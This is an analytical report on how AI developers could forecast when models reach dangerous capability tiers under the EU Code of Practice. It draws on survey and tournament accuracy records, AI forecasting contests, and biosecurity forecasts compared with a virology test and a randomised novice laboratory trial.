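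The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier would need, so the forecast timeline indicates how long the developer has to build them. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must also act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the model's release.

### What developers publish

Signatories must give the AI Office their complete frameworks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that they also have to publish summarised versions. OpenAI's summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control, but gives no date, range or probability for reaching any of them. A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI expects to reach its next cyber tier in three months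 or three years, though the complete version may contain timelines.

OpenAI's definitions would also make a public forecast hard to check. Its second cyber tier includes models that substantially help small organisations overcome bottlenecks in scaling up attacks. People could argue at length about whether a model had done that, whereas anyone with a suitable set of challenges could test for METR's eight-hour tier. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and says they may change substantially. If a company rewrites a tier, nobody can properly score its earlier forecasts of when its models would reach that tier.

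OpenAI lists inputs about both the wider field and its own models, including model tests, outside research, market analyses and monitoring after release. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much weight to give a field-wide trend against a test result.

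Vague frameworks were common before enforcement began. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers in every area would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

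AI Frontiers identifies a more specific weakness in how companies model risk. Companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds but don't estimate the actual risk. A developer that works this way may collect good general evidence about the number of attackers or the state of society's defences but have no step in its process that uses it.

### Should the Code prescribe a method?

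The Code specifies what developers should consider but provides no rule for combining it, and the choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose an expert panel puts the chance that a developer will reach its next tier within a year at 5%, while an estimate based on the developer's own tests is 40%. The linear average is 22.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 15.8%. A cautious developer might use the higher figure, 40%. If the developer had planned to start building new safeguards once the chance reached 20%, it would start now if it used the linear average or the higher figure, but wait if it used the geometric mean of odds.

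There are good reasons not to write a formula into the Code. Analysts have many real cyberattacks to study but no record of AI-assisted pandemics, so a method that suits one risk may not suit the other. Methods are also still changing, so a required formula could soon be out of date. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic argued more generally for flexibility and for combining public visibility into safety practices with "private sector agility".

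The reason to set a method for combining evidence in advance is the same as the reason to set risk tiers. AI Frontiers values the tiers because companies must decide in advance what level of capability would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. But a developer that can choose how to combine its evidence after seeing the test results keeps much of that discretion, because it can pick whichever rule puts the estimate in the tier it prefers.

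A reasonable compromise would be for each developer to choose its own method but declare it in advance. The developer would state its starting estimate, which evidence that estimate already reflects, and how much particular test results would change it. The AI Office could then check whether the developer had followed its method and whether it had counted any evidence twice. The existing duty to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind timelines is a step towards this.

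Official guidance could make such an expectation explicit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) does something similar for a different part of the Code, the duty to assign responsibility within a company for managing systemic risk. It analyses the legal wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

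### Pooling forecasts from several developers

Signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a presentation, and participants discussed using the clause on joint forecasts to pool and anonymise twice-yearly forecasts from developers. Signatories raised questions about frequency and compliance. CADE's account of the July meeting does not mention the idea, and joint forecasting remains optional under the Code.

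Pooling forecasts would draw on each developer's knowledge of its own unreleased models, which outside experts lack. It could also expose weak assumptions. If a company expected to reach some level of capability in three years and its competitors expected to reach it in nine months, the company would have a reason to re-examine its forecast. Pooling would also build a track record faster than any company could alone. Ten developers forecasting four risks twice a year would produce 80 forecasts annually, although many would depend on the same trends and so would not test accuracy independently.

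But the companies would first have to forecast the same event, and each defines its own tiers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, distinguishes "tracked" from "critical" capability levels, while OpenAI uses numbered tiers. Averaging the dates when companies expect to reach their own next tiers would mix different events. It would be better to ask all of them about one measurable result, such as success on METR's eight-hour hacking challenges.

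Even then, an average could hide the most important answer. Suppose four of five developers estimate a 5% chance of reaching that level within six months and the fifth estimates an 80% chance. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%, but the chance that at least one developer reaches it is about 84%, if all five estimates are right and the outcomes are independent. Publishing the five answers without names would reveal the outlier, but the AI Office would still need to know which company gave it to check that company's safeguards.

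Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small group, and the European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only a few companies. In the example, a company that answered 5% could calculate from the published mean that the other four averaged almost 24%. It would know that at least one competitor expected rapid progress, and might easily guess which. Developers that foresee this may give less candid answers.

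If forecasts are fully anonymous, nobody can find out which companies forecast well. An independent organisation could keep the names confidential and score each company's record. With enough results, it could test whether giving more weight to the better forecasters, as Cooke's classical model does, improved the pooled forecast.

Developers using the pooled figure would also have to avoid counting their own evidence twice. Suppose a company estimates 40% and four others each estimate 10%, so the mean of all five is 16%. To give its own view and the others' equal weight, the company should average 40% with 10%, which gives 25%. If it averages 40% with the pooled 16%, it gets 28%, because the pooled figure already includes its own estimate, which ends up with 60% of the weight.

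### Incentives to forecast too late or too early

A developer also has a stake in what it forecasts. A late date can postpone costly safeguards, because Measure 4.2 requires action when a developer can foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable. An early date might appeal to investors as a sign of rapid progress. A company that mainly wants to avoid being wrong is safest giving a very wide range.

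The developer also has some control over the outcome. It defines the tier, chooses many of the tests and can influence when they take place, so it could make a forecast of a late date appear accurate by testing late. A forecast can also prove wrong because the developer took it seriously, for example if it expected to reach a dangerous tier in six months and slowed down to prepare. Anyone scoring these forecasts would need to know why the dates changed.

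The Code contains some checks on developers' forecasts. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report that includes its plans for developing the model further over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. If a company's framework estimates that its models will reach the next tier in two years, but the report describes a large imminent gain in the relevant ability, the AI Office can ask the company to explain. Independent evaluators may also find that a model is closer to a tier than its developer thought. However, the Code says the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also makes deliberate bias harder to prove.

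Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. A pooled forecast that others will soon reach a tier could seem to justify using such a clause. At the July meeting, the AI Office stressed that developers should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, adds that a developer must document which competitor's model it is using for comparison, information that an anonymous forecast could not provide.

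## How accurate general forecasts of AI progress have been

A field-wide forecast is a good starting point for a developer's own estimate only if similar past forecasts have been close. Researchers can now compare several large sets of forecasts with what happened. Forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, but they have done worse over longer periods and on AI's effects in the world. When they have misjudged AI's future capabilities, they have usually underestimated them.

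### Scoring a forecast

The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and subject experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The Brier scores are

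superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, so the experts risked little by giving the higher probability. On average, the forecast nearer the true probability scores better, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The experts' forecast was better if the true probability was above 5.45%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, but a single outcome cannot show whether it was.

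The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one person said 1% and another said 0.1%, they score 0.980 and 0.998, although one thought the event ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9, and is infinitely bad for anyone who said 0%.

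Forecasters often give a range, or interval, for quantities such as revenue. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should have about 80% coverage.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, surveyed forecasters on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. Most of the forecasters found the survey through the newsletter or social media, and were not typical of AI experts. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

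| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
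| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts to be mostly right. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the median forecast was almost exact. The other three forecasts missed by 7 to 20 points. A later correction to the OSWorld outcome, from 66.3% to 72.6%, made that forecast's error larger than it first appeared. The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most closely connected to a serious harm. Some forecasters who explained their answers had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought that developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

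FrontierMath also provides a small natural experiment in combining general forecasts with one developer's results. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The announcement therefore removed most of the error, although forecasters slightly overreacted. They may have overreacted partly because the 25% score came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, later measured o3 at 18.7%.

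The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. These forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain their low revenue forecast. Their median forecast for public concern was about three times too high.

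Coverage averaged about 77% across the seven questions, close to the ideal 80%. But the 111 people who gave a range for revenue were all forecasting the same number, so an unexpected result made many of them wrong at once. As a test of calibration, the survey's more than 900 intervals are therefore closer to seven observations.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which helped to create the survey, reports that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks does little to support that date, because people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can predict a benchmark correctly and still disagree about how much it matters. Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly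 better, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Early evidence on 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, and its forecasts cover the whole year. Until they can be scored, there is only scattered evidence on how 2026 compares with expectations.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster scored in August ten predictions made in January. Five predictions gave AI about an 80% chance of completing a particular task by the end of the year, such as solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. The other five gave it about a 20% chance, for tasks such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. The forecaster concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead of schedule and logistics roughly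 on schedule.

The probabilities have held up better than that suggests. They implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (five times 80% plus five times 20%). By mid-August it had probably completed three, and a fourth "in spirit", which was to produce research good enough for a top mathematics journal. Counting the fourth, AI is ahead of schedule with more than four months left, but not by enough to make the forecast a dramatic failure.

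Revenue has again grown very fast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in May at $47 billion. That is one and a half times what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together at the end of 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered a longer period and a wider range of subjects. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

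Both groups underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

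These four results should raise our trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters, but how much depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, Bayes' rule would let us multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. However, the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four results. If we treat them as one surprise and compare the averages, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since a forecaster who was wrong about language models in general would have been wrong on every row.

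Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

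Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that did not happen, and the simple rules do well on both. Still, a developer that commissions a panel to forecast a quantity with a long, steady record should at least compare the panel's forecast with an extension of the past trend.

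### A panel that keeps forecasting

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters regularly since mid-2025, so it can show how their opinions change as evidence arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked participants to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the published record had made most of the increase that the median participants expected over eight months.

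The experts forecast that the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Wiblin notes that the horizon at 50% success had been doubling every four months since the middle of 2024. At that pace, the 80% horizon would exceed six hours by the end of 2026. The forecast therefore depended most on whether it used a six-year or a two-year average rate of growth.

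The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. They gave even odds that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such a model. Without one of these assumptions, their two answers are inconsistent.

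Panelists have also raised their expectations of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the average forecast for AI in 2040 rose over nine months by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The comparison covers 264 people who answered both times. Well-calibrated forecasters often revise their forecasts, but the revisions should not be predictable. A single upward revision is little evidence of poor calibration, but if the forecasts rose in each new survey, the panel could improve them by anticipating the next revision.

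Readers of such surveys also need to check the exact question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel's published report presented one result as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, when the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of events in 2030. An expert who was sure that a fifth of the panel would choose it would answer 20%, even if that expert thought rapid progress was almost impossible. A developer that used the figure as a prior would be mistaking a forecast of the panel's answers for a probability of rapid progress.

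A panel's membership can affect its forecasts as much as how the questions are asked. The AI Digest forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030. The experts on the standing panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed by 2100, and their median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. The two groups used different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 20-year gap.

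### Forecasting one developer's results

All these forecasts concern the field, or whichever developer leads it. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to link forecasts more directly to evidence about its own systems. Phuong and colleagues showed professional forecasters the results of the company's dangerous-capability tests and asked when later models would pass. The results give forecasters a starting point that a field-wide trend doesn't, and running the same tests on later models can show whether the forecasts were right. But outsiders can score the forecasts only if the developer keeps the tests unchanged and publishes the results.

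The AI Digest survey included forecasts about one developer, a simpler version of the approach this report considers, and Epoch AI has been able to check them. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. With only three questions, this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but it is not evidence of skill. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

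The biological forecast went wrong because many forecasters paid too little attention to one of the two ways to meet OpenAI's definition of high risk, which was giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. They argued that the other way, helping an expert to develop a novel threat, was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. Epoch AI also notes a separate study in which both biologists and superforecasters underestimated how much AI would help with biological work.

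OpenAI sets the ratings and sometimes raises them as a precaution, so a higher rating might reflect a more dangerous model or a more cautious company. A forecaster has to predict both how dangerous the model will be and how cautious OpenAI will be.

Conditional forecasts can show in advance how much a test result would change forecasters' minds. In the pilot study on very rapid AI progress, superforecasters changed their forecasts substantially when they assumed that AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. But METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that forecasters said they would learn little from AI beating humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected AI to reach the top score on that benchmark by 2027. The result was likely whether or not rapid progress was coming, so its likelihood ratio was close to one. AI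 did beat the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025. A developer that treated this as an alarming discovery about its own model would have been double counting, since the forecast already allowed for it.

### AI systems as forecasters

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and AI systems can now do much of the same work. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions that both teams answered (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26 for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The four best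 individual forecasters that season were still human.

Other contests support the same conclusion. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance. *The copier line* objects to the benchmark's questions from prediction markets because entrants can see the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on those questions may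 therefore take less insight than it appears to.

The Metaculus contests also provide evidence on whether to give better forecasters more weight. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. In the spring analysis, Metaculus chose the best bots using one set of questions and tested them on another, avoiding the unfair advantage in the early evidence for Cooke's weights. Small teams did best there too, probably because adding many weak forecasters dilutes the good ones' predictions.

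For AI risk, the more serious doubt is whether this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a risk would change if a model passed a certain test. Combining general and developer-specific evidence depends heavily on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists consulted for the article thought that the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

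AI systems, like people, have also tended to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by September. The standing expert panel had also been too cautious, giving a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030, as Aigazine reported.

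Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a similar pattern across science. They tested six models on advances published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, which is about chance, and its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average. The lateness is partly a result of the test's design. The test drew its dates from advances that had already happened by March 2026, so any forecaster who thought some of them might take longer would look slow. The models also lacked the search tools and multi-stage methods that the best forecasting systems use.

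AI forecasters are therefore better used to supplement a panel than to replace it. Their main advantage is how much work they can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) estimates that an AI system can do a week of research in half an hour. Its author, a forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, works with an AI forecasting company. A developer could have an AI system update hundreds of conditional forecasts each time a test result came in, and ask people to examine those that changed most. The developer should be slow to treat agreement between the AI and the panel as confirmation, since both have made the same mistake about AI progress. If a developer asks its own model to forecast the risks that model poses, a flaw in the model could also affect the forecast.

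### From benchmark scores to rare harms

The accurate forecasts have mostly been about measured quantities with a recent trend and a deadline about a year away. Forecasters have struggled to predict sudden leaps, such as the olympiad gold, and the effects of AI's capabilities on the world. In the 2025 survey, forecasters came close on several benchmarks but missed revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Forecasting harm also requires predicting the effects of capabilities, and potential misusers and the defences they would face are harder to observe than paying customers.

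Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for why forecasts have underestimated AI progress since 2022. The first is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the misses may amount to one large piece of bad luck and give no reason to expect the next forecast to be too low. The second is that good forecasters usually start from historical rates and adjust slightly, which may work badly in a field where a few broad regularities drive rapid change. The record is too short to decide between them. For safety deadlines, though, preparing too late leaves a developer with a dangerous model and no safeguards, which is worse than wasting some money by preparing too early. It therefore makes sense to plan for the early end of a general forecast, even if the middle turns out to be right.

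No such adjustment is possible for forecasts of rare catastrophes, because a forecaster's record provides little evidence of their accuracy. Suppose that some independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and a forecaster gives each one 0.1%. After 100 forecasts, there is a 37% chance that none of the events has happened, in which case the forecaster will have a better Brier score than someone who correctly said 1%. It takes about 300 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event, and nobody will collect that many outcomes for AI catastrophes.

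Good calibration on other subjects is a poor substitute for a record of accurate AI forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million forecasts from four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. A forecaster's average record can therefore hide a bias on the questions where mistakes would do the most harm.

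The 2022 tournament was a more direct test because the same people forecast both short-term events and risks to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate their short-term forecasts were and how worried they were about the long-term risks. Accuracy so far gives no reason to side with either the optimists or the pessimists. The next group of questions, including some about existential risks, resolves in 2030. Most forecasts of those risks were very low, so if no catastrophe happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% will both score almost perfectly.

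## Biological risk: expert forecasts checked against tests of models

Some of the beliefs behind forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic are easier to check than the forecasts themselves, which nobody can score yet. In one feared scenario, AI models acquire the practical knowledge of expert virologists, and people with little training use the models to make a dangerous virus. Researchers have asked experts when models would match virologists on a test and how much the models would help novices in a laboratory, then compared the answers with results. Models matched the virologists years earlier than the experts expected, but helped novices less than they expected.

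### A forecast tied to a test

In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

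Participants then made conditional forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top team in early 2026. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

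These two figures also show roughly how likely the experts thought such a result was. For a single consistent forecaster,

overall risk = p × (risk if AI matches the team) + (1 − p) × (risk if it does not)

where p is the probability that AI matches the team in time. With an overall risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, p can be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If p were 10%, the risk without a match would be about 0.17%. Medians from a group need not fit together exactly, but the 0.3% seems to have assumed that AI would probably not reach this level so soon.

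A later test can show that this assumption is wrong. If AI has matched the team, p becomes 100% and the forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, without the panel having to meet again. The test result has a likelihood ratio of about five. Any AI model can meet the condition, so a test of one developer's model can change a global forecast.

The 1.5% figure led the researchers to check whether models had already matched the top team, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Working with SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025, so the change in the forecast was due almost at once. The median participant had not expected a model to reach this level until after 2030.

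The risk may not have risen fivefold. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. This was slightly lower than their estimate if AI scored well on a written test, although enabling synthesis would be far more alarming. The difference between the estimates is too small to mean much, but their similarity suggests that the experts expected practical ability to come with the test score, or took the score as a sign of rapid progress in general.

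### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested the practical side directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

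Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the scientists who assessed the work did not know who had used AI. Three core tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the trial used a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task, including a warm-up and an extension.

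| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

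The trial was too small because its designers had expected many more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 in a million. At 16% it would have been about 1 in 280, and at 10% about 1 in 10.

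There are also signs that AI helped modestly. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. These steps are not independent evidence, because the same people took part in all of them and anyone who failed an early step could not complete the later ones.

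### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
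| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the least accurate, and much of their error was unrelated to AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. They may have underestimated how hard the work is to learn because they do it every day.

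Superforecasters did best here, whereas subject experts did better on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Neither result justifies ignoring the other group. The groups in this study were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of simulated resamples of the forecasters.

The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them estimated it again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

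This change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity rather than evidence.

The starting figure of 0.3% is more puzzling. These forecasters answered after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the top virologists. If they had agreed with the earlier panel's conditional forecast, they would have started near 1.5%. They were different people, and they answered a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, either they did not know about the test result or they thought it mattered much less than the first panel had expected.

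The second panel's 0.2% is a better starting point than the first panel's 1.5%, because the second panel's forecasters knew the trial's results and could also take account of o3's score. The second panel lowered its forecast by a third after the trial. A developer that applied the same reduction to the first panel's 1.5% would get 1.0%, five times the second panel's forecast.

### Forecasts for the next trial

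The second panel also forecast the outbreak risk given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

These forecasts are more useful to a developer than a forecast tied to a written test, because the trial measures something closer to the harm. A developer whose model helped 15% of novices succeed could interpolate between the first two figures and estimate a risk of about 0.5%. The forecasts also imply that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk. That is plausible, since most people who could make a virus would never want to start an epidemic.

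Others expect practical help to matter more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks.

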